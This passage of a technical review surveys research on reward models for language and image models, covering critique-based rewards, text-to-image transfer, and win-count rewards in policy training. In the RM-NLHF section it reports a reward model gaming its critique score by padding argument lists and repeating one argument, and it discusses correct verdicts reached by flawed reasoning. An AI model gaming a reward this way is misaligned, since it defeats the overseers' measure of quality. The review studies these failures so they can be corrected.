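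Li and colleagues work out what such training aims at. With no limit on what the scoring function could represent, and setting aside the comparisons between a caption and its own altered copy, the best score would be

*s* = (1/β) × log(*p* / *q*) + a constant,

where *p* is the probability of the caption among real captions of that image, *q* is its probability among the rejected captions, and β is a constant. The choice of rejected captions therefore decides what the model counts as good. If they all come from other images, the score measures only whether a caption suits the picture's subject, and the caption with the blue fence does almost as well as the true one. A head trained that way reached 99% accuracy on its training pairs and then did worse on a benchmark than the untrained model.

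The same formula explains why Li and colleagues edit captions with a program instead of asking a language model to write bad ones. A language model's captions differ from people's in length and style as well as accuracy, and the head would learn all these differences. When the researchers trained a head to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images, it scored 36%, well below chance, on Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark of human-labelled pairs.

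The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points above GPT-4o, and roughly matched GPT-4o on Multimodal RewardBench and its successor. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024. Wang, Huo and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.1% on Multimodal RewardBench, where the 32-billion-parameter version scored 73.3%.

The lead over GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench also comes from one type of question, which tests spotting claims that the image doesn't support. The head scored 81.0% on these questions, which make up most of the benchmark, against GPT-4o's 67.6%. Its training on altered captions gave it practice at finding false details. On general questions it scored 47.5%, slightly below chance. Giving the three categories equal weight cuts the lead to 2.5 points.

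The method uses labelled data only to choose which layer the head reads from. Li and colleagues made this choice with Multimodal RewardBench, so they treat that benchmark as part of development and rely on the other two as tests. The choice matters because the best layer beat the last one by 5.8 points on the 4-billion-parameter model. Choosing one layer out of a few dozen should take far fewer labels than training a reward model, especially since several neighbouring layers do about equally well. The layer twelve below the top worked best on both the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, and it also worked on a model from another family.

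Training the small head on edited captions also worked better than training it on RLAIF-V, a curated set of pairs with AI feedback. With 15,000 pairs of each kind, the edited captions gave scores three to four points higher on Multimodal RewardBench. That advantage may hold only when the rest of the model is frozen. Training the whole model on the curated pairs, instead of only the head, raised its accuracy by 11 points.

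A further experiment shows how much the choice of edits matters. Li and colleagues trained one head on edits that CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, can easily detect, and another on edits that CLIP mostly misses. The two heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on Multimodal RewardBench, excluding a category distorted by answer length, but on VL-RewardBench they differed by 6.4 points on unsupported claims and by 6.6 points, in the opposite direction, on reasoning. Whoever picks the edits therefore decides which answers the reward model will favor, a decision that annotators would otherwise partly make.

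The frozen model may also contain more information about preferences than the head can extract. On the successor to Multimodal RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 64.6% when prompted to write out its judgements, against 59.9% for the head, though the head uses less compute.

### Reasoning reward models for images

Developers usually train generative reward models for images by reinforcement learning on labelled multimodal pairs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained UnifiedReward-Think this way in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. The model judges generated images and videos, and written answers about them. They began with about 105,000 labelled examples and UnifiedReward, an existing reward model that gives short judgements.

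Wang, Li and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 5,000 critiques of generated images written by GPT-4o. The model then wrote its own critiques for the remaining examples. They trained it to imitate the critiques that reached the right verdict, and used GRPO on the examples it had got wrong. The table gives the average over VL-RewardBench's three categories after each stage.

| Stage | VL-RewardBench |
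|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 66.6% |
| After imitating GPT-4o's critiques | 66.0% |
| After imitating its own correct critiques | 69.3% |
| After GRPO | 72.3% |

GRPO without critiques raised the starting model's score by less than a point, to 67.4%. But a model trained with critiques scored 71.3% even when it gave its verdict immediately. If that holds elsewhere, a developer could have the model write long critiques during training and skip most of them once it is in use.

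UnifiedReward-Think also gives some evidence that skill at judging carries over between tasks. GPT-4o's critiques were all about generated images, but after training on them, the model could also write useful critiques of videos and of answers to questions.

*R1-Reward* focuses on stabilizing reinforcement learning. Its algorithm, StableReinforce, adds clipping and filters out extreme advantages, and training moves gradually to harder examples. It also rewards consistency between the critique and the verdict, because the model's reasoning sometimes supported one answer while its verdict chose the other. Wang, Huo and colleagues list R1-Reward at 71.4% on VL-RewardBench and 80.0% on Multimodal RewardBench.

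### From text labels to images

Wang, Huo and colleagues argue that the shortage of multimodal labels need not hold this training back. In their view, weighing two answers against a request is much the same skill whether or not the request includes a picture, so a model can learn most of it from text. Their method, MSRL, trains InternVL3.5, an open model that reads images and text, in several steps:

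1. The model learns to write critiques from 40,000 HelpSteer3 examples that include annotators' reasons.
2. It trains by reinforcement learning on 400,000 labelled text pairs, with eight rollouts per pair and the usual format and accuracy rewards. The parts of the model that process images stay frozen.
3. It trains by reinforcement learning on 19,442 multimodal pairs in which a caption by GPT-5 replaces each image or video. A correct statement of the type of task, such as "image understanding", earns an extra 0.2. Some text pairs from the previous step stay in the mix so that the model doesn't forget what it learned.
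4. The caption-trained model writes several critiques of each pair and takes a majority vote. A program keeps the most confident critique among those that agree with the vote. The model then learns to write both the caption and that critique from the image itself, a step that the researchers call cross-modal knowledge distillation.
5. It trains by reinforcement learning on 20,038 multimodal pairs with the original images and videos.

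The 8-billion-parameter version scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.6% for a generative model trained on the same multimodal pairs. Its score on Multimodal RewardBench rose from 76.2% to 80.5%, only half a point above R1-Reward. The gains extended to tasks that seem to have little to do with text, such as choosing the better of two generated videos, where accuracy on GenAI-Bench rose from 68.3% to 81.4%.

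The 66.6% model had learned only to predict a letter, without critiques or reinforcement learning, so the 9.3-point difference isn't all due to the text pairs. Removing one step at a time gives a better idea of what each contributes.

| Training | General | Unsupported claims | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only, same multimodal pairs | 57.2% | 74.5% | 68.2% | 66.6% |
| Full MSRL | 75.4% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
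| Without text training | 62.7% | 73.4% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Without reinforcement learning on captions | 73.2% | 76.3% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| Without distillation | 72.4% | 75.8% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Without the last multimodal step | 70.8% | 74.6% | 72.4% | 72.6% |

Leaving out the text training lowers the average most, by 7.1 points, but that version also lacks the introduction to writing critiques, so the drop can't be attributed to the 400,000 pairs alone. The smaller drops from leaving out the caption training (1.6 points) or the distillation (2.5 points) could be chance. Li and colleagues calculate that a 6.6-point gap on VL-RewardBench is 3.6 standard errors, which makes one standard error about 1.8 points.

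Most of the improvement from text came on general questions, where accuracy rose from 62.7% to 75.4%. The head trained on altered captions scored below chance on these questions. A reward model can learn from captions what is true of a picture, but captions contain no information about which of two acceptable answers people prefer. Preference labels contain that information, even when they come from conversations without pictures.

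Wang, Huo and colleagues also tried the last step with 5,000 multimodal pairs instead of about 20,000. They report that accuracy still improved substantially and conclude that extra multimodal labels bring diminishing returns once a model has learned to judge text. The ablations fit that conclusion, since dropping the last step entirely lowers accuracy by 3.3 points, and cutting it to a quarter of its size probably lowers accuracy by less.

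### What MSRL saves

The 5,000-pair version of MSRL uses many more than 5,000 labelled multimodal pairs, because the caption step also starts from such pairs and the model's reward there depends on matching their labels. If the samples for the caption step and the last step don't overlap, full MSRL uses about 39,500 labelled multimodal pairs and the reduced version about 24,400. The version without the last step uses more than 19,000.

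That is still much less than the 105,000 labelled examples used for UnifiedReward-Think, which scored 3.6 points lower on VL-RewardBench. The two projects started from different models, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

MSRL's text labels far outnumber the multimodal labels it might save. Its 400,000 text pairs come from the million that Wang, Mu and colleagues assembled for GRAM-R² from six public datasets: MultiPref, CodeUltraFeedback, Unified-Feedback, Prometheus2-Preference, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Skywork collection. The datasets include labels from both people and models, in unclear proportions. MSRL doesn't compare the two sources, so it can't show whether InternVL learned to judge from the human labels or the model labels.

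At a dollar per label, 400,000 human labels would cost $400,000, about ten times as much as 39,500 multimodal labels. MSRL's labels cost little because the text datasets already exist and anyone can download them. A company whose text labels were private or legally unusable would have to buy them or have a language model write them. The 40,000 HelpSteer3 examples would be especially expensive to replace because they include the annotators' written reasons.

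The cost of compute also offsets part of the saving. At eight rollouts per pair, one pass through the text pairs produces 3.2 million critiques, compared with about 160,000 for the multimodal step.

MSRL also depends on GPT-5 for captions. It needs about 30,000 of them, because tasks that involve two generated images or videos need two captions per pair. Buying the captions is probably much cheaper than hiring annotators, but it brings in knowledge from a stronger model. In a side experiment, Wang, Huo and colleagues replaced the images in VL-RewardBench with descriptions by GPT-5. Models trained on captions scored between 73.8% and 75.5% on this version, almost as high as full MSRL with the real images. Much of the benchmark thus tests how well a model judges text, provided that a good enough model has already described the picture.

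Captions are likely to work less well when the preference depends on how something looks. Two pictures of a monk among ruined statues can have nearly the same caption even if one has better lighting or a badly drawn hand. If the captions leave out that difference, the model has to predict the label without the information that explains it, and reinforcement learning will reward it for using any other difference that happens to predict the label.

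## The case for collecting reasons as well as choices

A preference label doesn't record the annotator's reasons, so a reward model can match the label for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. One reply offers sympathy and a bulleted list of suggestions. The other explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. A reward model picks the sympathetic reply, but the only reason in its critique is that bullet points are easier to scan. Because the verdict matches the label, a reward based only on the verdict still reinforces the critique.

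Several research groups argued in 2026 that the binary label is therefore the problem. They want more information about each pair, usually the annotator's written reasons, so that training can reward a good critique as well as a correct verdict.

### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares judging with mathematics. Most mathematics problems have so many possible answers that bad reasoning rarely leads to the right one, whereas a judge has only two possible verdicts, so bad reasoning often does. People who train models on mathematics often drop multiple-choice questions or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer, but they can't rewrite a comparison of two answers that way.

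A reward model's accuracy gives a rough estimate of how many of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. Suppose a model with accuracy *a* either identifies the better answer reliably or picks one at random. Random picks are right about as often as they are wrong, so if the model is wrong on a share 1 − *a* of the pairs, it is right by luck on an equal share. Lucky guesses then make up (1 − *a*) / *a* of its correct verdicts, which is a quarter at 80% accuracy.

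Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often models gave correct verdicts with flawed critiques on HelpSteer3, whose annotators explained their choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where its verdict was correct, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. Applying the coin-toss calculation to the three models' accuracies on HelpSteer3 gives 22%, 24% and 54%, so guessing could account for many of these cases. On MATH-500, correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare.

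Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the critiques. It picked out the arguments strong enough to decide the comparison by themselves, both in the annotator's critique and in the model's, and counted how many matched. Two arguments matched only if they made the same point about the same answer. The score was

F1 = 2 × matches / (arguments in the model's critique + arguments in the annotator's critique),

and a critique with a score of 0.5 or less counted as flawed.

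This test is strict. If the annotator found a fatal error, the grader ignores the annotator's other points. A critique that finds the same error and adds two more arguments then scores 2 / (3 + 1) = 0.5 and fails. A critique also fails if its reason is sound but the annotator didn't mention it. The mathematics test checked whether a solution was valid by comparing it with a reference solution, so the difference between the tests may explain part of the contrast.

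The researchers validated the grader on only 49 hand-labelled critiques. Gemini agreed with their labels on 45, or 92%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. It agreed on only 36 when it judged the same critiques without seeing the annotators' reasons. This is a good argument for collecting human reasons, because even a strong 2025 model was much worse at recognising a bad critique without them.

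Using a different grader, Lai and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of flawed critiques on HelpSteer3 at 12.4%, less than half the other estimate. Their grader, the newer Gemini 3 Pro, compared each critique with a summary of several annotators' comments. Both groups still find that the specialised reward models do worse than Gemini. In Lai and colleagues' test, two 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 gave flawed critiques for 33% and 51% of their correct verdicts.

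Lai and colleagues compared two judges of similar accuracy and found that the one whose correct verdicts more often came with flawed critiques trained the worse policy. The judges were the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model and Qwen3-14B, which had not been trained as a judge, and their accuracies were within a point of each other on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, 59% of the Reward Reasoning Model's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B's verdicts kept improving, while the one trained with the Reward Reasoning Model's verdicts got worse even as its reward rose.

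Across the reward models tested, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the trained policies' average scores, while the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and a sound critique had a correlation of 0.95. These figures come from a small set of mostly related models, so they are suggestive at best.

### A bonus for finding the annotator's reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues' training method, RM-NLHF, keeps the usual check on the verdict and adds a bonus for the critique. A rollout in the wrong format gets −1. Otherwise its reward is

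- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the critique's F1 score is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the F1 score is above 0.5,

where λ is at most 1. The cheaper GPT-5 mini grades critiques during training. It agreed with the hand labels on 42 of the 49 examples.

Suppose six of eight rollouts choose the warm reply to the panicking user. The annotator also chose it, writing that it acknowledges the user's stress. Three of the six critiques give that reason, and the other three praise the layout. With λ = 1, the mean reward is 1.125, and the advantages are +1.12 for the three critiques that give the annotator's reason, −0.16 for the three about layout, and −1.44 for the two with the wrong verdict. Under outcome-only reward, the critiques about layout would receive an advantage of +0.58.

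The bonus also provides a training signal when all eight verdicts are right. ConsistRM's critique bonus does too, but it rewards critiques that resemble the model's other critiques, while RM-NLHF rewards critiques that resemble a person's.

The reward model still found ways to exploit the score. When the score counted only how many of the annotator's arguments it had found, the model learned to write excessively long lists of arguments. With the F1 score, it eventually learned to repeat the same argument many times, so the researchers had the grader give repetitive critiques a score of 0.

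Most preference datasets don't contain written reasons. In the main experiment, 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs, or 22%, had human critiques, all from HelpSteer3. For the rest, a second model called MetaRM predicts the bonus. MetaRM starts as a copy of the reward model, with a last layer that outputs a number. It reads the prompt, both answers and a critique, and learns to predict the reward by minimizing the squared error on pairs that have human critiques. On the other pairs, a correct verdict earns

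1 + max(0, MetaRM's prediction − 1).

The researchers update MetaRM at every step because a frozen version became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed. Giving the bonus only to pairs with a human critique worked worse than giving every pair an outcome-only reward, which they attribute to conflicting reward signals.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers hid the human critiques for half of HelpSteer3 and used MetaRM for that half instead. The results were comparable to those with all the critiques, though the researchers warn that this may not hold for unfamiliar kinds of data.

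The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, against 61.6% for the same model trained without the bonus. The researchers report the first average as 64.8%, but that doesn't match the seven scores in their table, so the gain is 1.9 points instead of 3.2. The effect on policies looks larger. Four language models compared answers from policies trained with the two reward models, and on average they preferred the RM-NLHF policy's answer 52% of the time and the other policy's 39%.

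### Checking reasons one by one

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls its measure rationale consistency. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team and two universities, use a language model to split the annotators' comments into separate reasons. They allow only one-to-one matches between these and the reasons in the reward model's critique, so one vague remark can't earn credit for several.

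In one example, a user asks for advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both choose the answer that people preferred. The annotators gave four reasons, including that the other answer never mentions Tips and exceeds the limit. o3 found three of these reasons and o3-mini found none. o3-mini cited as strengths the preferred answer's emoji and its heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but didn't check whether the other answer kept to the limit.

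The training reward depends on where the matching reasons appear in the model's list. At each match, the researchers calculate the share of the model's reasons up to that point that match, then add up these shares and divide by the number of human reasons. If the annotators gave two reasons and the model lists them first and third, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If it lists them fourth and fifth, the score is (1/4 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.33. The reward equals this score if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so a correct verdict with no matching reason also gets 0.

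This work also provides some of the clearest evidence that outcome-only reward makes critiques worse. After outcome-only training, the model found 21% of the annotators' reasons on HelpSteer3, down from 25%, and the share of its own reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. After training with the new reward, it found 37% of the annotators' reasons. On creative writing labelled by other annotators, it found 25%, up from 24% before training, so most of the improvement didn't carry over.

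In R-Align, by Lai and colleagues, a rollout receives a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and a grading model finds that its critique agrees with a reference critique, and nothing otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference critiques. For HelpSteer3 it combined the annotators' comments, but for the other datasets it had to work out a justification from the label alone. If that label was wrong, the reference would contain a justification for the wrong answer, and the reward would reinforce it.

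Scoring a critique against a reference can also penalize a good reason that the reference omits. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a minor problem, because the strongest models' critiques rarely disagree with the references. Since one of those models wrote the references, the agreement may partly reflect ways of reasoning that strong models share.

### Scoring a critique without a reference

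Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, use no references. They treat a critique as a "decision certificate", an argument that should justify its verdict, and use language models to check it in three ways. Soundness measures whether the evidence supports the critique's claims. Coverage measures whether the critique addresses the important differences between the answers, which a separate model lists without seeing the critique. Decision support measures whether the sound claims are enough to justify the verdict.

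The decision support score uses weighted criteria for each kind of question. On general questions, correctness and following instructions count for 30% each, completeness for 25% and clarity for 15%. Suppose a critique shows only that the warm reply is clearer. In the worst case, the blunt reply is better on everything else, and the balance is 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70. Rescaling the balance to run from 0 to 1 gives a score of 0.15. If a critique instead shows that the warm reply is more correct and follows instructions better, the worst-case balance is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and the score is 0.60.

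The overall score is the geometric mean of the three measures, so a critique that scores 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. Sun and colleagues use the scores to select critiques for supervised fine-tuning and then to build pairs for DPO, without online reinforcement learning. If all the sampled verdicts for a pair are correct, the model can still learn to prefer the best critique to the worst.

They also tested whether critiques respond to the evidence by changing an important point in one answer from each of 1,000 pairs and checking whether the critique's assessment changed. The share that changed rose with training from 65% to 89% for a Llama model and from 87% to 93% for a Qwen model. The method also increased agreement with annotators' reasons, although the training hadn't used them. Human reasons may therefore not be the only way to improve critiques, but this method relies heavily on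 the language models that do the checking.

### Rubrics learned from human critiques

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer. An annotator's critique of one pair applies only to that pair, but a model can learn from many critiques what a rubric for a new pair should contain. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs that have human critiques and 48,000 that have only labels.

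First, Qwen3.7-Max turns each human critique into a rubric of key points. A smaller model, the rubric generator, then learns to write such rubrics from the prompt and the two answers alone. A third model, the verifier, checks the reward model's critique against the rubric and marks each key point as correctly covered, missing or misstated. If *m* points are covered, *u* are missing and *e* are misstated, the score is

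*q* = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

With two points covered, one missing and one misstated, *q* is 4/7, or about 0.57. The reward is 1 + λ*q* for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

EnGRICH also uses the rubric when every verdict in a group is wrong. The reward model revises one of its critiques, given the rubric and the verifier's marks but not the label. If the revised verdict is correct, the revised critique replaces the original, and GRPO has a success to reinforce. The rubric generator also continues to train, and it gets more reward when its rubrics give higher scores to critiques with correct verdicts than to those with wrong ones. After training, the reward model works without the rubric generator or the verifier.

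Continuing to train the rubric generator was essential. With Gemma 3 12B as the reward model, the full method averaged 70.3% over seven benchmarks. When Li, Wang and colleagues stopped training the rubric generator after it had learned from the human critiques, the average fell to 66.7%, slightly below the 67.4% from outcome-only reward. The rubrics therefore improved on outcome-only reward only after further training with the preference labels. EnGRICH reduces the need for critiques more than for labels, since it still uses 60,000 labelled pairs.

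### Results with and without a check on critiques

Each method's developers compared it with outcome-only training of the same starting model, and the table gives the average accuracy of both. Each row uses a different set of tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method and model size | Pairs with human critiques | Tests | Outcome-only | With critique check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
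| RM-NLHF, 7B | 36,255 of 164,062 | Seven benchmarks | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| Rationale consistency, 14B | All | RM-Bench, JudgeBench | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| R-Align, 14B | HelpSteer3 pairs only | HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2, PPE Preference | 76.4% | 78.0% |
| Decision certificates, 8B | None used | RM-Bench, JudgeBench | 60.9% | 64.1% |
| EnGRICH, 4B | 12,000 of 60,000 | Seven benchmarks | 65.9% | 69.2% |

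All five methods improved accuracy, but the gains from RM-NLHF and rationale consistency shrank or disappeared when another group tried them. Li, Wang and colleagues trained models with both methods on their own data, starting from the same two models they used for EnGRICH.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only GRPO | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rationale consistency | 65.9% | 66.6% |
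| RM-NLHF | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

RM-NLHF's only gain was 0.3 points, on the smaller model. Rationale consistency did no better than outcome-only training on either model. The developers of a competing method ran this comparison and may have tuned their own method more carefully. Rationale consistency was also at a disadvantage because it could train only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, while outcome-only training used 60,000 pairs. It still nearly matched outcome-only training. Reasons may be able to replace labels, or the other 48,000 labels may have added little. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't include an outcome-only model trained on just the 12,000 pairs.

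### Critiques or more labels?

A written critique costs more to collect than a simple choice, so a developer has to decide whether to buy reasons or more labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues think the extra burden is small, because careful annotation projects already ask people for their reasons to get more reliable choices. For such projects, the only extra work is organising the reasons as separate points. Developers who collect only choices would have to pay for the writing.

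Suppose writing reasons takes two minutes, which costs 40 cents at $12 an hour. The 12,000 critiques used for EnGRICH would then cost $4,800. If an annotator needs five minutes to read a pair and choose, the same money buys 4,800 more labels, an increase of 8% on EnGRICH's 60,000. An increase that small seems unlikely to raise accuracy by three points. If the answers are short and a choice takes 30 seconds, the money buys 48,000 more labels, and it is much less obvious whether critiques or labels are the better purchase.

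The main experiments in these five papers keep the labels fixed and add critiques, so they don't compare methods at equal annotation spending. Li, Wang and colleagues come closest to that comparison. They kept all 60,000 labels and varied the number of human critiques from none to 12,000, and accuracy rose with the number of critiques. This shows that critiques are useful to a developer who already has the labels, but not that buying critiques is better than buying more labels. Any comparison at equal spending should also include decision certificates, which gained about three points without human critiques.

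## Generative and scalar reward models compared on the same data and in training

Leaderboard results aren't enough to determine whether generative or scalar reward models are better. A fairer test uses the same base model and preference pairs for both and changes only the kind of reward model. Even then, the model that ranks answers better doesn't always train the better policy, so the test should measure both ranking and policy quality.

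### Ranking accuracy

Wang, Gan and colleagues ran this test while developing GRAM, a generative reward model trained to write answers before it is trained on preference labels. They trained plain generative and scalar models on the same 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, starting from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The generative models output only a letter, with no critique. The table shows accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and on two benchmarks less like the training data, RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, an older test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

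| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, 3B | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Generative, 3B | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| Scalar, 8B | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Generative, 8B | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Scalar with an added text-writing loss, 8B | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |

The scalar models scored 2.5 to 3 points higher on the familiar data, and the generative models scored about six points higher on RewardBench. Wang, Gan and colleagues think the Bradley–Terry loss is such a strong training signal that a capable language model overfits to it. They expect the generative model to learn something more general because its task is noisier, with two answers and a set of instructions in each input. They didn't test this explanation separately.

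The last row of the table shows that training the 8-billion-parameter scalar model to keep writing text as well as scoring closed more than half of the gap on RewardBench and most of it on HHH-Alignment. So some of the scalar model's weakness may come from how developers usually train it rather than from its numerical output. But the same training lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all three tests, so it isn't a dependable fix.

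Other same-data comparisons mostly favour generative models, but by smaller margins. The generative baseline for GRAM-R² beat the scalar one by two to three points on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. For images, Wang, Huo and colleagues trained baselines of both kinds for MSRL. On VL-RewardBench, the scalar model scored higher at 4 billion parameters (61.2% to 60.5%), and the generative one scored higher at 8 billion (66.6% to 64.3%). Scores on that benchmark have a standard error of nearly two points, so neither gap is strong evidence that one kind of model is better.

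These three comparisons share a lead author, so they are less independent than results from three separate groups. In contrast to all three, Feng, He and colleagues found in their work on the dual-weighted objective that small judges trained with GRPO did much worse than Bradley–Terry models. A generative model's advantage on a shared dataset therefore depends on how it is trained.

### Choosing among many answers

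Wang, Gan and colleagues also compared the reward models in best-of-N. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 244 answers to each test prompt, and each reward model picked one. They measured how far the picks had moved from the model's ordinary answers with the formula

KL = log *k* − (*k* − 1) / *k*,

where *k* is the number of answers. This gives 3 for about 54 answers and 4.5 for 244.

Two more scalar models then scored the picks. One was trained on Unified-Feedback, like the reward models in the test, and the other on a different dataset whose preferences were closer to the test prompts. The scalar reward models' picks did well with the first scorer and worse with the second. Past a KL of about 3, the second scorer's ratings fell for both the plain generative and plain scalar models, so picks from 200 answers were rated lower than picks from 54. GRAM's picks didn't show this decline.

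The generative models' better results with the second scorer match their lead on RewardBench, and the scalar models' results with the first match their lead on familiar pairs. Both patterns fit Malik and colleagues' finding that a benchmark can predict best-of-N results well. No people judged the picks, but both scorers were scalar models, so a bias toward text-based verdicts shared with the scorers can't explain the generative models' success.

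There is less evidence from policy training. Wang, Gan and colleagues trained a Llama policy with PPO and had GPT-4 compare its answers with a fixed set of answers. The length-adjusted win rate was 3.1% before PPO, 4.1% with the scalar model that had the added text-writing loss, 5.8% with the plain generative model and 11.1% with GRAM. Without the length adjustment, the plain generative model led the scalar one by 1.4 points, or about 12 of the test's 805 prompts. GRAM's lead was much larger, but GRAM, unlike the scalar model, was also trained on unlabelled pairs.

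### Why verdict probabilities make poor rewards

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues asked why a reward model's advantage in ranking answers improves the policy so little. They trained generative and scalar reward models on HelpSteer3, then used each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO. At first, the generative model's reward was the probability it assigned to the verdict that the new answer was better than a reference answer.

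After writing a critique that favors A, the model is almost certain to output the letter A, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. In a related model that judges one answer at a time, 88% of the probabilities after a critique were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues replaced the probabilities with win counts, either among the answers in a GRPO group or against fixed reference answers from an earlier version of the policy. The table gives results with 8-billion-parameter reward models. AlpacaEval2 measures a length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4's answers, WildBench gives a score out of 100 for answers to real users' prompts, and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

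| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 27.4% | 46.6 | 38.8% | – |
| Scalar model's score | 33.2% | 49.8 | 42.0% | 8.2 hours |
| Verdict probability | 35.8% | 48.3 | 41.2% | 10.5 hours |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 56.6 | 46.4% | 13.2 hours |
| Wins within the group, eight votes per comparison | 40.0% | 57.8 | 47.4% | 15.2 hours |
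| Wins against fixed references | 39.4% | 58.1 | 47.8% | 10.6 hours |
| Wins against fixed references, eight votes per comparison | 41.3% | 59.8 | 48.6% | 11.8 hours |

With verdict probabilities, the policy trained with the generative model scored higher than the one trained with the scalar model on AlpacaEval2 and slightly lower on WildBench and MATH-500. With win counts, it scored higher on all three.

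### A tournament of four answers

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the user who is panicking about a presentation. Reply 1 is warm and suggests a single practice run, reply 2 is warm but vague, reply 3 is blunt, and reply 4 gives advice about fonts. Comparing every pair takes six comparisons. If the better reply wins each time, replies 1 to 4 have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12, so GRPO gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

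Now suppose the reward is the probability of beating a reference reply of average quality, and the four probabilities are 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01. The advantages are then +1.01, +0.99, −0.99 and −1.01. The policy learns to prefer warm replies but gets almost no signal that the reply with practical advice is better than the vague one.

Comparisons can also contradict each other. Reply 1 might beat reply 2, reply 2 beat reply 3, and reply 3 beat reply 1. If all three also beat reply 4, they tie with two wins each. Wang, Zhu and colleagues use eight votes per comparison. They accept the most lopsided results first and drop any later result that would complete a cycle. If reply 1 beat reply 2 by 7–1, reply 2 beat reply 3 by 6–2, and reply 3 beat reply 1 by 5–3, they would drop the last result and rank the replies 1, 2, 3, 4. Without this step, the AlpacaEval2 score fell by 0.6 points with the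 smaller reward model and 1.9 with the larger.

Within a group, win counts only partly reflect how much better one answer is than another, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues say that they do. If the ranking is consistent, four answers get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, however close they are in quality. Four almost identical answers would therefore produce the same advantages as four very different ones, and GRPO would train on differences that barely exist.

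Fixed references avoid this problem because replies can tie. If the four replies beat 7, 7, 4 and 1 of eight references, the advantages are +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Allowing ties may be one reason fixed references usually worked a little better, though Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to having a standard that doesn't change as the policy improves. The number of comparisons may matter too. With eight replies per group and eight references, the fixed-reference version makes 64 comparisons per prompt, while a tournament makes 28. For groups of this size, fixed references require fewer comparisons than a tournament only when there are three references or fewer.

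More computation doesn't explain the whole gain from win counts. In a test with 3-billion-parameter reward models, Wang, Zhu and colleagues averaged verdict probabilities over as many critiques as the win counts used. The resulting policy scored 30.1% on AlpacaEval2, compared with 36.4% for the policy trained with win counts within the group.

The case against scalar models is weaker than the table makes it look. Both models were trained on HelpSteer3's labels, but only the generative model was also trained on its written explanations. A developer could also rank answers by their scalar scores and count wins from that ranking, using one forward pass per answer, but the experiments include no policy trained this way. Part of the generative model's advantage may therefore come from ranking. GPT models judged the chat results, and GPT-4o helped select which version of each policy to test.

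### Judges that reason and judges that don't

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared generative judges that write out their reasoning with ones that give only a letter. They tested no scalar models, but their comparison is relevant because written reasoning is the main argument for generative models. They tested whether it helps in policy training at many combinations of size.

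Raychev and colleagues chose story writing, where no program can check the result. The original labels come from pairs of stories that people posted on Reddit in response to the same prompt, with the higher-voted story counted as better. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which they call Gold, on 21,000 of these pairs to predict the letter labeling the better story. Gold agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs, and they then used it in place of human readers.

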